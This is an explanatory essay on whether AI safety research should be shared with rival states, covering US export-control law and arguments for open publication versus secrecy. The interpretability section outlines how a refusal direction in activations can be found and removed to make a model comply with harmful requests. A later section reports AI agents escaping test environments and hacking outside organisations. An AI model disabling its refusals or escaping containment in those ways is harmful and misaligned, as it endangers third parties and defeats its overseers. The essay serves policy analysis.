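# National competition and the publication of AI safety research

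## What safety research is and how states can restrict it

AI safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. Companies, universities and government institutes do this work and publish much of it in papers anyone can read. Governments and AI companies increasingly describe it as a source of national advantage. This national competitiveness framing, which presents safety work mainly as a way for one country to outdo another, raises the question of whether researchers should share methods for controlling AI with rivals. Some people would publish safety methods openly, some would keep them secret, and some would share them selectively. How much choice researchers have depends on what they have to disclose and which laws apply to it.

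Alignment, the best-known branch of the field, means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two answers from a model, over many pairs. Engineers train a scoring model to predict those choices, then adjust the original model until its answers score well.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of many layers. A researcher might record the activations for a thousand requests that the model refused and a thousand that it answered, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations that may track refusal. If adding that direction makes the model refuse harmless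 requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones, the researcher has found part of the mechanism behind refusal and also a way to disable it.

Evaluation means measuring what a system can do and how it tends to behave. For example, evaluators might ask a model questions about troubleshooting virology lab work and compare its score with trained virologists' scores to judge whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

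An AI system's capabilities are the things it can do, whether useful or harmful, such as writing software, proving theorems or breaking into a network. Capabilities research tries to extend what systems can do, and it is not clearly separate from safety research. Human feedback training, for example, made models better behaved and also made them much better products. A capability spillover is a gain in capabilities that results from safety work. Much of the disagreement over publishing safety research is about how common and how large these spillovers are.

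### What there is to disclose

Sharing a safety method can mean anything from mentioning it over lunch to seconding staff for a year. It helps to distinguish between sharing the idea, the paper, the code and data, the model weights, and the help of the people who did the work.

The basic idea behind a result is useful even without the details. After Hiroshima, every government knew that a fission weapon would work and could spend money on one with some confidence. Similarly, a company that hears that a competitor can detect lying from a model's activations learns that the search isn't hopeless and roughly where to look, though it still has to do all the research itself.

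A paper adds the method and the results, so a competent team can try to rebuild the work. The team may then lose weeks working out details the paper omits, such as how the researchers cleaned the data, which settings they tried and dropped, and which apparent findings came from bugs. With the code and data, the same team can run the original program, check that the numbers match, and start modifying it. The data can cost more than the code, since a large set of human comparisons or expert-written test questions may require thousands of hours of paid work.

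Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Recipients get all of the model's capabilities, along with its safety training, without paying for the training run. They can inspect the model's internals, as interpretability researchers want to do. They can also retrain the model, which may remove its safety training, and nobody can recall a copy once it has been shared.

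Researchers also have tacit knowledge, know-how that passes between people who work together and that documents do not capture. Papers, code and weights contain a solution to the problem their creators faced. Someone who did the work can also look at a different model, with a different design and training history, and explain why the method is failing on it. Ranking people above papers, code and weights is only roughly right, since a rival interested mainly in capabilities would presumably prefer the weights to a month of any researcher's time. A laboratory trying to make its own systems safe may well find the month more useful.

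### The legal instruments

Classification is the most direct way for a state to stop disclosure. Under the ordinary US system, an official who decides that releasing information would damage national security assigns it a level of secrecy, and then only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, which excludes a company's privately funded alignment method.

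US law treats nuclear information differently. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. The Department of Energy treats such data as "born classified". The National Academies explain that the information is secret from the moment it exists, without any official decision and even if the government had no part in the work. On this reading, a physicist working alone can produce research that she may not publish.

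Congress has passed no equivalent of the Restricted Data rules for AI. Those rules can still apply to safety research in one narrow case. An evaluator testing whether a chatbot will provide nuclear weapon design information could create Restricted Data by writing detailed questions and reference answers for the test.

Patent secrecy orders can also apply to work done without public money. Normally, an inventor who gets a patent publishes the invention in return for a temporary monopoly. The US patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, and if an agency finds that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. In practice, these orders affect people who apply for patents, since a researcher who only posts a paper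 online never submits the work to the patent office.

Export controls are a broader tool. They are laws that require a licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreigners. In the United States, according to Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025), the State Department handles weapons, the Treasury handles sanctions, and the Commerce Department handles "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. Commerce acts through its Bureau of Industry and Security, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. If any agency has authority over a piece of AI work, it is usually the Bureau.

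An exporter first checks whether an item is "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, nearly everything in the United States or of US origin is subject to them unless an exemption applies. That includes "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. An item subject to the regulations does not always need a licence, so the exporter then checks whether it appears on the Commerce Control List, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

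Knowledge is mostly controlled through its connection to a listed item. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Technology and Software Notes*, the controls cover technology "required" for the development, production or use of such an item. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argues that basic machine-learning algorithms would usually not count as "required", even where the finished model is a controlled item, because they have so many other uses. A general interpretability method would probably be excluded for the same reason. The American list once included an entry for the weights of certain advanced models, but the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule behind the entry and removed it from the list in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unlisted items can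 still fall under "catch-all" controls. According to SIPRI, these generally apply where the end use is nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or a military purpose in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

US export controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country. When someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person who is also there, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats it as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Permanent US residents do not count as foreign persons, but a researcher on a work visa does. The rules define "release" to include visual inspection and oral exchange, so showing the researcher a document that contains controlled technology, or describing the technology aloud, is enough. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government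 lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's AI models, and lifted the order on 30 June.

The field recruits worldwide, so restrictions on conversations matter more to it than restrictions on shipments. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) warned that limiting what American researchers may discuss with non-American colleagues would make US laboratories less attractive to the people they most want to hire.

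A government that pays for research can write restrictions into the contract. Typical restrictions are prepublication review, in which an authority reads a paper before it appears and may ask for changes or a delay, and a ban on foreign citizens joining the team. Scientists can refuse these terms by turning down the money. United States policy limits such restrictions. A 1985 presidential directive, reprinted in *Contract Accord 7* by the university and industry group UIDP, makes classification the proper means of controlling federally funded fundamental research.

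Finally, a company can get much of the effect of classification by not publishing its research, which requires no statute or action by an official. Trade secret law and non-disclosure agreements help it punish employees who leak. Because a decision not to publish leaves no public trace, this kind of restriction is the hardest to count.

### What the exemptions cover and what they leave exposed

Most safety research is outside export control today because its authors publish it, and the public-domain exemption covers published knowledge. Under US regulations, information counts as published once it is available to the public with no restriction on sharing it further. It can be made available through a subscription open to anyone, a public library, an open conference or an ordinary website. Sending a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers also qualifies if the authors intend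 to make it public if it is accepted. Patents and published patent applications are outside the controls unless a secrecy order covers them.

A companion exemption, for fundamental research, protects work before it is published. It covers technology and software arising from research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The researchers must intend to publish and must have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exemption does not depend on whether a journal accepts the paper, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The definition is not limited to universities, so a company's safety team can qualify on the same terms.

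Other countries have similar rules through the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states, including the United States but not China, agree on common control lists and then put them into their own law. SIPRI describes general exemptions for information "in the public domain" and for "basic scientific research". These cover safety research less well than the American rules do, because Wassenaar's definition of basic research excludes work aimed primarily at a practical objective, such as making a particular product behave as intended. Some interpretability research would qualify as basic research, but much alignment research would have to be published to be exempt.

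Regulators wrote these exemptions and can narrow them. The Bureau already controls some material even after it is published on the internet, namely certain encryption software and computer files ready for use in machines that make gun parts.

The largest gap concerns results that nobody intends to publish. The regulations explicitly make technology from research subject to export control once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep it restricted or proprietary. The state can therefore require a licence for a safety method that a company keeps secret as an asset, but not for one the company has published. The fundamental research exemption also covers only what comes out of a project. If a company lends a university controlled, unpublished technology to study, the exemption does not cover the loan.

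Research done under publication limits can also lose its exemption from export controls. A short delay to protect patent rights doesn't affect the exemption, nor does a sponsor's check that the paper doesn't reveal its confidential information, but a sponsor's general right to withhold permission to publish does. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, gives its staff a stricter rule of thumb that a project loses the exemption if sponsors or the government must approve publication, or if the team has accepted limits on members' citizenship. The separate regulations on arms exports have a parallel test. Oklahoma State University tells its researchers that, under those regulations, a university that accepts restrictions on publication can no longer call the work fundamental research. Under the Commerce rules, the results qualify for the exemption again once the restrictions expire or the sponsor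 lifts them.

The exclusion does not cover controlled equipment, work done outside the United States, barred partners or dealings with embargoed countries, as the University of South Florida notes in *Resources for SRAs*. Private advice has no exemption of its own either. Wassenaar's definition of technology covers "technical assistance" as well as "technical data", and assistance includes training, working knowledge and consulting. An adviser can safely explain a published paper, but anything she adds from memory is treated as unpublished technology.

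### One result, followed through the rules

Suppose an American researcher at a company in California finds a pattern in a model's activations that appears when the model asserts something it has internally represented as false, so the pattern can serve as a crude lie detector. She received no government funding, the finding does not concern nuclear weapons, and she has not applied for a patent, so classification and secrecy orders don't apply.

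She explains the finding at a whiteboard to a French colleague who is in the country on a work visa. An oral exchange counts as a release, so if the finding is subject to the regulations, she has just made a deemed export to France. If she is free to publish the finding and intends to, it is fundamental research and the regulations do not apply. They do apply if the company has decided to keep the detector for its own products, because the finding is then proprietary technology. Even so, she would be unlikely to need a licence today, because a general method for reading activations does not obviously match anything on the control list. If the Bureau added an entry for such methods, the company would need permission before she explained the finding to this colleague or to any other whose nationality required a licence.

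If the company lets her publish, she may send a draft to a co-author in Toronto, because they both intend to publish it, and then post the paper and the code on a public website. Anyone may then read them, including a military laboratory in a rival state, and she needs no licence. The company withholds the weights of the model she studied and the examples she used to build the detector, and these still count as unpublished after the paper is posted.

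A few months later, a foreign laboratory asks her for help because the detector doesn't work on its model. She can go through the paper on a video call, since the public-domain exemption covers published material. But the laboratory has already read the paper. It needs to know that the early layers are useless, that the detector goes off whenever the model writes fiction, and that four of the obvious improvements make it worse. She hasn't published any of this. Unless it belongs to further work that she is free to publish and intends to, sharing it would transfer unpublished technology to a foreign recipient, and the exemption would not apply.

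She would again need no licence for most recipients, because the list has no matching entry. That changes if the laboratory is on a US list of barred parties, is in an embargoed country, or does certain weapons or military-intelligence work. In the weapons and military-intelligence cases, the Bureau regulates the activities of Americans as well as the items they send, so limiting herself to what is in the published paper might not protect her.

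A breach of export controls would probably go unnoticed. SIPRI points out that national authorities have much more trouble detecting transfers of software and knowledge than shipments of goods, and have to rely on measures such as audits with digital forensics. It adds that some researchers may not realise they are exporters.

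## The case for publishing safety research to everyone, rivals included

Supporters of open publication want researchers to post safety methods where every laboratory in the world can read them, including a rival's military laboratories. They don't ask anyone to release model weights or the recipe for a stronger model. They argue that a country loses little by sharing its safety research and becomes safer itself.

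### Why a rival's accident matters at home

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own, and the agent escapes from the test environment and starts breaking into computers across the internet, including some at American hospitals. If an American laboratory had a method that would have stopped the escape and kept it secret, the secrecy has harmed Americans. This shared-harm argument gives American laboratories a reason to publish even if they feel no goodwill towards their Chinese rivals, and it gives Chinese laboratories the same reason.

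*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with Casper, Mindermann and Galeev as lead writers, makes the same argument and adds a second way for harm to spread. A few well-publicised accidents anywhere can make people uneasy about AI in general, so a country can lose some of its benefits even if the accidents had no physical effect there.

The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists several real escapes by AI models from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models compromised three outside organisations that month. Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also went beyond the intended scope of their safety tests, and Reuters reported that OpenAI agents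 had hijacked a German website. The damage was much smaller than the catastrophes that worry safety researchers, but some of it affected people with no connection to the developers, including people in another country in the German case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google employ many of the people who do safety research, so a shortage of published methods can't have been their main problem, which weakens a simple version of the argument for publishing.

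Sharing research also takes little effort. A method that took a team a year to find may take a reader an afternoon to understand, and one laboratory's use of it doesn't stop others from using it. Supporters therefore often call AI safety a "global public good", meaning something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. The label fits the reduced risk better than the method, because a company can keep a method secret but can't stop other countries from benefiting when that method makes its own system safer.

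### What else publication would achieve

Secrecy makes it harder to find out whether a safety method works. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that secrecy keeps outsiders from making a system either safer or more powerful, but that developers get more objective feedback about capability than about safety, so they can fool themselves about safety more easily. A company that overrates its model's programming ability finds out when the programs crash, but if it overrates its lie detector, it may find out only after the model has lied about something important. If so, outside scrutiny would help safety more than capability.

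Bostrom offers this as speculation, and he also notes that sharing code and algorithms may leave different developers' systems with the same flaw. Sharing safety methods carries the same risk. If ten companies rely on one published lie detector, a model that can fool the detector can deceive any of them.

Publication also reaches developers who could use a safety method but would never have invented it. A company with thirty engineers may well have a dangerous model but is unlikely to have an interpretability team. The 2026 Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models, which anyone can download, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Some developers of closed models can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and other developers are close to releasing similarly capable models with open weights. Carefully filtering the training data is currently the safeguard that is hardest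 to remove from an open-weight model, but developers have to do it before training. An American laboratory that published a good filter would protect Americans if a Chinese company used it to train an open-weight model.

A third benefit of publishing safety research is that it can help governments verify international agreements. If two governments promise not to deploy any model that fails a test for deception, each needs to know what the test measures and whether the other side ran it honestly. They can't establish this with a secret test. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, discussed this problem in Venice. The resulting *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes global funds for research on verification, including ways to check a developer's test results without exposing its secrets. It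 also calls for researchers from different countries to build and stress-test these tools together, since a state has little reason to trust a tool that only its rival has inspected. This argument is strong for verification tools but weaker for other safety research. Publishing the exact test questions also has a drawback, because developers can then train their models to pass them.

Finally, openness can show that concern about safety is sincere. A company or government that warns of disaster, asks for restrictions and keeps the remedies to itself looks as if it is protecting its lead. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) urges readers to take a warning from Anthropic seriously, but not to use it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing. A suspicious reader in Beijing can at least test and use a published method. Publication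 is weaker evidence of what a laboratory will do in future, because it can stop publishing. Bostrom similarly argues that a policy of openness that developers can reverse doesn't credibly commit them to sharing the benefits of advanced AI.

Some defenders of openness go further and say that it makes a country stronger. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* summarises a 1989 essay in which Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secrecy does a country more harm than good in long-run technological competition. Kantrowitz defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions, which is much less than every working detail of every method. His argument therefore supports publishing a model's test results more clearly than publishing its training code.

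### Why treat safety differently from capabilities

Bostrom's paper explains why the case for open safety research doesn't extend to all AI research. He considers openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities, goals and plans separately, and reaches different conclusions about them.

He worries that openness about science and code could make the race to build advanced AI closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them reach the frontier together. Suppose the leading developer needs six months to build and test a way of controlling its system. With a two-year lead it can take that time and stay ahead, but with a two-month lead a less careful competitor would overtake it during the delay. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

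Bostrom writes that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. He wants developers to share what they know about risks and methods of control. He would also let outsiders do safety work on advanced systems where this doesn't reveal too much sensitive information. But the outsiders best placed to find errors need access to the system itself, which may reveal how it works.

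*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, bases a policy for states on a similar distinction. Its example is a better way to detect deceptive outputs, discovered in the United States. If the government classifies the method, American systems become a little safer and everyone else's stay as dangerous as before. Publishing it makes rivals' systems safer too, and the United States keeps its lead because the method doesn't help anyone train a bigger model. The post presents this as giving up a very small amount of lead time for a much larger reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

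The proposal covers training code, evaluations and the results of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Third parties would have to reproduce a developer's safety results before the developer could deploy the system. An independent standards body would decide what counts as alignment, and international inspectors would check compliance, much as they do for nuclear material. According to the post, security agencies are unlikely to agree to any of this. It argues that legislatures should force them to, as they have with freedom of information laws and inspectors general, before exemptions for national security become entrenched.

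The weak point is the claim that alignment methods give no advantage. The post concludes that these methods don't help anyone build better products, which contradicts its concession that human feedback training improves both alignment and capability. For papers on such mixed methods, it suggests removing the capability-relevant details, or accepting a small loss where that is impossible. But removing details makes a result harder to reproduce, and the proposal would require reproducibility. The post also expresses hope that open alignment methods will help prevent AI-enabled dictatorship. Citizens of a democracy could use them to check on their government, but a dictatorship could use them to make its surveillance systems more obedient.

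### Who holds the view now

The plainest endorsement of sharing safety research is the statement from the first IDAIS meeting, held near Oxford, which called AI safety a global public good and asked for "advances in safety shared widely" (IDAIS 2023). The Venice statement a year later asked states to cooperate on safety and treat it as separate from their competition over capabilities. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the fourth statement, from Shanghai in July 2025. That statement asks developers to demonstrate safety, and calls for verifiable international limits on what AI may do and for research into systems that are safe by design. None of these three requests is for sharing methods. The Shanghai signatories included a researcher at Anthropic, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun, and Fu Ying, a former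 Chinese vice foreign minister.

More people from industry contributed to the Singapore documents. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) identifies "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that developers would gain from sharing widely, even with competitors. It compares them to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but work together on safety information and standards. The 2026 edition had contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and its claims are more guarded. It defines the areas of mutual interest as those where collaboration carries minimal downside risk, and makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property. The contributors took part as individuals, so the document doesn't commit their employers to publish anything.

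These endorsements are less independent than they look, because Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin all signed the Shanghai statement and sat on the 2026 Singapore steering committee. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated advisers for it. The report is a good example of shared knowledge, pooling evidence about capabilities, risks and safety, but it doesn't oblige any government or company to share its methods.

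Some governments also pay for research that others can use. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund with more than £15 million for outside researchers. Grants like these spread methods as long as the recipients publish, which academics usually want to do.

In China, support for the idea goes beyond the scientists at IDAIS. Two members of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, co-wrote *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* with Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025). The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites this report when it describes areas of low-risk collaboration. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed safety commitments by early 2025, and that one of China's seven most senior officials had warned against unrestrained competition in AI.

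Western readers can see more agreement in Chinese statements on AI safety than is there. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against assuming that Chinese and Western views are converging, and treats a safety pledge signed by DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies in December 2024 as a case of imagined convergence. The confusion comes partly from the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese policy document that supports AI *anquan* may be about keeping models under human control, or about protecting data and policing content. A method for controlling models may be of little use for protecting data or policing content.

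The two governments have done much less than the scientists propose. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The summit between Presidents Trump and Xi that followed produced no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Alerts would be useful, but a country could warn its rival that something had gone wrong without sharing a method for preventing it.

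### What the argument depends on

The shared-harm argument can be written as a comparison. Let *a* be the chance that a rival adopts a published method, *d* the resulting fall in the rival's chance of a serious accident, and *H* the harm that such an accident would do at home. Let *L* be the value of any competitive advantage that publication gives away. Leaving aside the other benefits, publishing is worthwhile when

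*a* × *d* × *H* > *L*.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an accident in the rival country would cost the home country $1 trillion, and the method would cut the probability of that accident from 2% to 1%. If the rival is certain to adopt the method, publishing saves the home country an expected $10 billion, which would justify giving away $1 billion of competitive advantage. If the chance of adoption is below 10%, the expected saving is less than $1 billion, so the case for publishing can fail even when an accident abroad would be terrible.

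One way the argument can fail is if *L* is large. The argument requires safety to be reasonably separable from capability, and a capability spillover worth $20 billion to the rival would reverse the result. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists advances in a rival's capabilities among the risks of cooperation, but also finds that geopolitical rivals already cooperate on safety research.

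The case is also weaker if the rival is unlikely to adopt the method. If the chance is only one in twenty, the expected saving falls to $500 million, less than the $1 billion loss. The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives some reason to worry about this, concluding that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that better ones won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. A rival may also lack the tacit knowledge to make a published method work. And in the close race that Bostrom describes, developers would be reluctant to adopt anything that slowed their systems down. Publication should therefore do the most good when a method is cheap to run and easy to install.

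The rival must also keep most of the safety it gains. It might instead take more risks because the method has made each one less dangerous, which is called risk compensation. If the rival adopts the method and then releases models faster, until its chance of an accident is back up to 1.95%, the expected saving is again only $500 million. The temptation to do this is greatest for governments that think the race has a single winner. According to the German Marshall Fund, Trump wrote in 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a leader who believes that has a reason to give up a gain in safety for an earlier release.

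## The case for treating alignment as a national asset

A leader who believes the AI race has a single winner will want to know whether alignment helps to win it. Many American writers on security say it does, because a powerful system is of little use to people who can't control it. This can support two policies. The funding claim is that alignment deserves public money, since reliable AI wins contracts and wars. The secrecy claim is that the results should therefore be kept from rivals. Supporters of both claims talk about races, edges and Manhattan Projects, so an argument for funding can easily sound like an argument for secrecy.

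### Paying for alignment in order to win

The Trump administration adopted the funding claim in July 2025. Its policy programme, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), has an item headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". The item opens with a concession, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), that people poorly understand how the most advanced systems work. This makes the systems hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. According to IAPS, an AI policy think tank, the plan's remedies are a technology programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a place for this work in the government's strategic plan for AI research. Neither restricts publication. The same part of the plan encourages open-source AI, and a separate item deals with protecting commercial and government AI innovations. An official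 who wanted to guard alignment methods could cite that item, but would first have to argue that it covers them.

Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the software company AE Studio, spent much of 2025 urging Washington to treat alignment as a national asset. In *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control* (2025), a Wall Street Journal article, he argued that human feedback training turned an existing model into ChatGPT and added trillions of dollars to the value of AI. He wrote that the country that learns to keep AI aligned will have systems that fight for its interests. That December, in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?* (2025), Rosenblatt and his colleague Berg argued that alignment research speeds up capabilities, so whoever solves alignment wins the race. They asked the government to fund neglected research, set up research zones on federal land with built-in alignment requirements, and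 use Pentagon contracts to require suppliers to spend computing power on interpretability and reliable shutdown.

Treating alignment as a national asset doesn't require anyone to hide results. In an earlier essay, *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* (2025), Rosenblatt wanted publicly funded projects to share partial results openly, and argued that the field speeds up as more organisations contribute. He has also called for a "Manhattan Project" for alignment, in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How Trump can make AI safe*. He means a large increase in funding for unconventional research, not the extreme secrecy of the original project, and he wants Trump to pursue an international agreement alongside it.

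Rosenblatt stands to gain from this spending, because AE Studio offers alignment research to government buyers. His evidence about China is also weak. In June he described an $8.2 billion Chinese fund as dedicated to research on controlling AI. In December he and Berg described what appears to be the same fund as a national fund for investing in the AI industry. An industry investment fund is much weaker evidence that Beijing is racing to solve alignment.

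The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, relied less on the promise of better products. Its *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) compares a misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad. If an army ordered such a system to hack enemy servers, the system might hack the army's own instead, so beating China to it would not be a victory. The group wanted American companies to secure their servers against foreign hackers, but for misalignment it recommended safety precautions and mandatory outside evaluations, and did not mention keeping methods secret.

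*Off Target* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, applies the argument to military purchasing. Until recently, armed forces could do little with AI because it wasn't capable enough. As it improves, their use of it is limited by how far they can trust it. A planning system is worth more when it is connected to the command network, and a hacking system works best with access to the open internet, but a sensible commander would grant such access only to a system that seemed well aligned. The think tank expects the decisive advantage to go to whoever can field systems they can rely on. It wants federal agencies to fund alignment research that companies competing for market share neglect. It also wants ways to verify how a model was trained without exposing the developer's intellectual property, partly so that the United States can reassure other countries.

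Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a company's version of the argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He hoped that by 2027 interpretability would work like an MRI scan for AI and detect most of a model's problems. It would also open up markets such as mortgage lending, where lenders can't use an opaque model if the law requires them to explain their decisions. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in such industries, and that competitors who disliked this should invest in interpretability too. He also wanted academics and independent researchers to work on it, and rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices so that they could learn from each other.

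The export controls in Amodei's essay apply to chips. He argued that they could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that democracies could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He was also willing to withhold models. Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025) reports that Anthropic had stopped supplying Chinese companies and their subsidiaries, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. He asked for no such limits on interpretability research, but that could change if the research becomes commercially successful. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei recalled that Anthropic's early interpretability work had no commercial value. A company gives up little by publishing work like that, but would give up more by publishing a method that wins contracts from banks.

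### What the secrecy claim adds

Accepting the funding claim doesn't commit anyone to secrecy. Governments pay for weather forecasting partly because it helps their armed forces, but they still exchange observations with rivals.

The secrecy claim depends on further premises. The method must give the rival an advantage, and that advantage must outweigh what the home country gains when the rival has fewer accidents. Secrecy must also work, which it won't if the rival steals the method or discovers it independently. Finally, secrecy mustn't do too much damage at home. A method hidden from Chinese laboratories is usually hidden from American universities and competing American companies too.

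The comparison used earlier for publishing can be extended to cover these points. It set *a* × *d* × *H*, the expected harm at home that publication prevents, against *L*, the competitive advantage that publication gives away. Let *k* be the chance that secrecy really keeps the method from the rival, and let *C* be the cost of secrecy to research at home. If the rival would use a stolen method just as it would use a published one, guarding the method is worthwhile when

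*k* × (*L* − *a* × *d* × *H*) > *C*.

In the earlier example, publishing a method that the rival was certain to adopt saved the home country an expected $10 billion. Suppose publication would also give away a competitive advantage worth $20 billion. Guarding the method is then worth $10 billion if it is certain to stay secret, but only $2.5 billion if the chance of that is one in four, before subtracting the cost to American research. If the advantage is worth less than $10 billion, guarding the method is a mistake however good the security is.

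People who make only the funding claim can still give others reasons for secrecy. If alignment research speeds up capabilities as much as Rosenblatt and Berg think, *L* is large, and a reader may well ask why the United States should publish any of it, which their article doesn't address. Talk of a race can also support publication. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, suggests that if America and China insist on competing, they could compete at controlling AI, and she wants more published safety research.

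### Locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the best-known argument for secrecy in AI research. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, would automate AI research. He thought this would quickly lead to far more powerful systems, perhaps in less than a year, and that the first country to build them would have a decisive military advantage. Yet he wrote that American laboratories protected their work about as well as an ordinary startup does.

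He wanted them to protect model weights and "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs needed to build AGI, such as new uses of reinforcement learning and synthetic training data. He thought a lead in algorithms could be worth having 10 to 100 times as much computing power, whereas American chip controls raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold. He didn't expect tacit knowledge to protect the secrets, because Chinese engineers already knew how to run large training projects and someone could explain the missing methods in a one-hour call. His remedies included data centres cut off from outside networks, security clearances, constant monitoring of staff and strict limits on who knows what.

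His policy would hide a good deal of alignment research, although he never argues for hiding it. Alignment methods aren't on his list of secrets. His chapter on alignment, *Superalignment*, discusses published techniques, including lie detectors and his own work on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and points readers to a call for grant proposals. But he wants all research staff to work in rooms built for handling secret information, and he makes no exception for people who work on alignment. Their results would presumably need clearance before publication. He also credits human feedback training with making AI a commercial success, and hopes for a successor that works on systems smarter than people. A technique that valuable could easily count as an algorithmic secret.

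None of the authors discussed here explicitly argues for keeping alignment methods from rivals, though Aschenbrenner comes closest. The Trump administration, Rosenblatt (sometimes writing with Berg), the Center for AI Policy, CNAS and Amodei value alignment as a source of advantage but don't ask for secrecy. Only the administration, Rosenblatt and CNAS ask for public money. The Center for AI Policy wants regulation, and Amodei wants private investment, disclosure rules and chip controls. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander favours protecting American "technological secrets" from Chinese spies but doesn't say whether they include alignment methods. This is a small group of American authors, and an agency or company that favoured secrecy would have little reason to write an essay about it, so support for secrecy may be more common in private.

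### Would a rival hold back an unreliable system?

Suppose China's army wants AI agents to manage supplies in wartime, but in exercises the agents keep sending fuel to the wrong units. Its commanders would probably not deploy them. If an American laboratory published a method that fixed the fault, it would give China's army a working logistics system. The Center for AI Policy's missile comparison can also support this argument, since few governments would help an enemy fix missiles that kept exploding on the launch pad.

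This reason for secrecy is strongest when the rival can see the fault and won't tolerate it. Rosenblatt and Berg report that Chinese military strategists stress keeping systems under operational command, so China's army might well hold back an agent it didn't trust. Some alignment work is also specifically military. CNAS notes that armed forces need models that will deceive or use force when authorised, and only then. A method for training such models would help a rival fight, and most civilian developers would have no use for it.

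But a rival may deploy an unreliable system anyway. The United States has said it is willing to take that risk. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). A Chinese government that thought it was behind could easily reach the same conclusion. Aschenbrenner expects that armed forces will have to use very powerful systems fairly quickly, because a country that refused would be at the mercy of one that used them.

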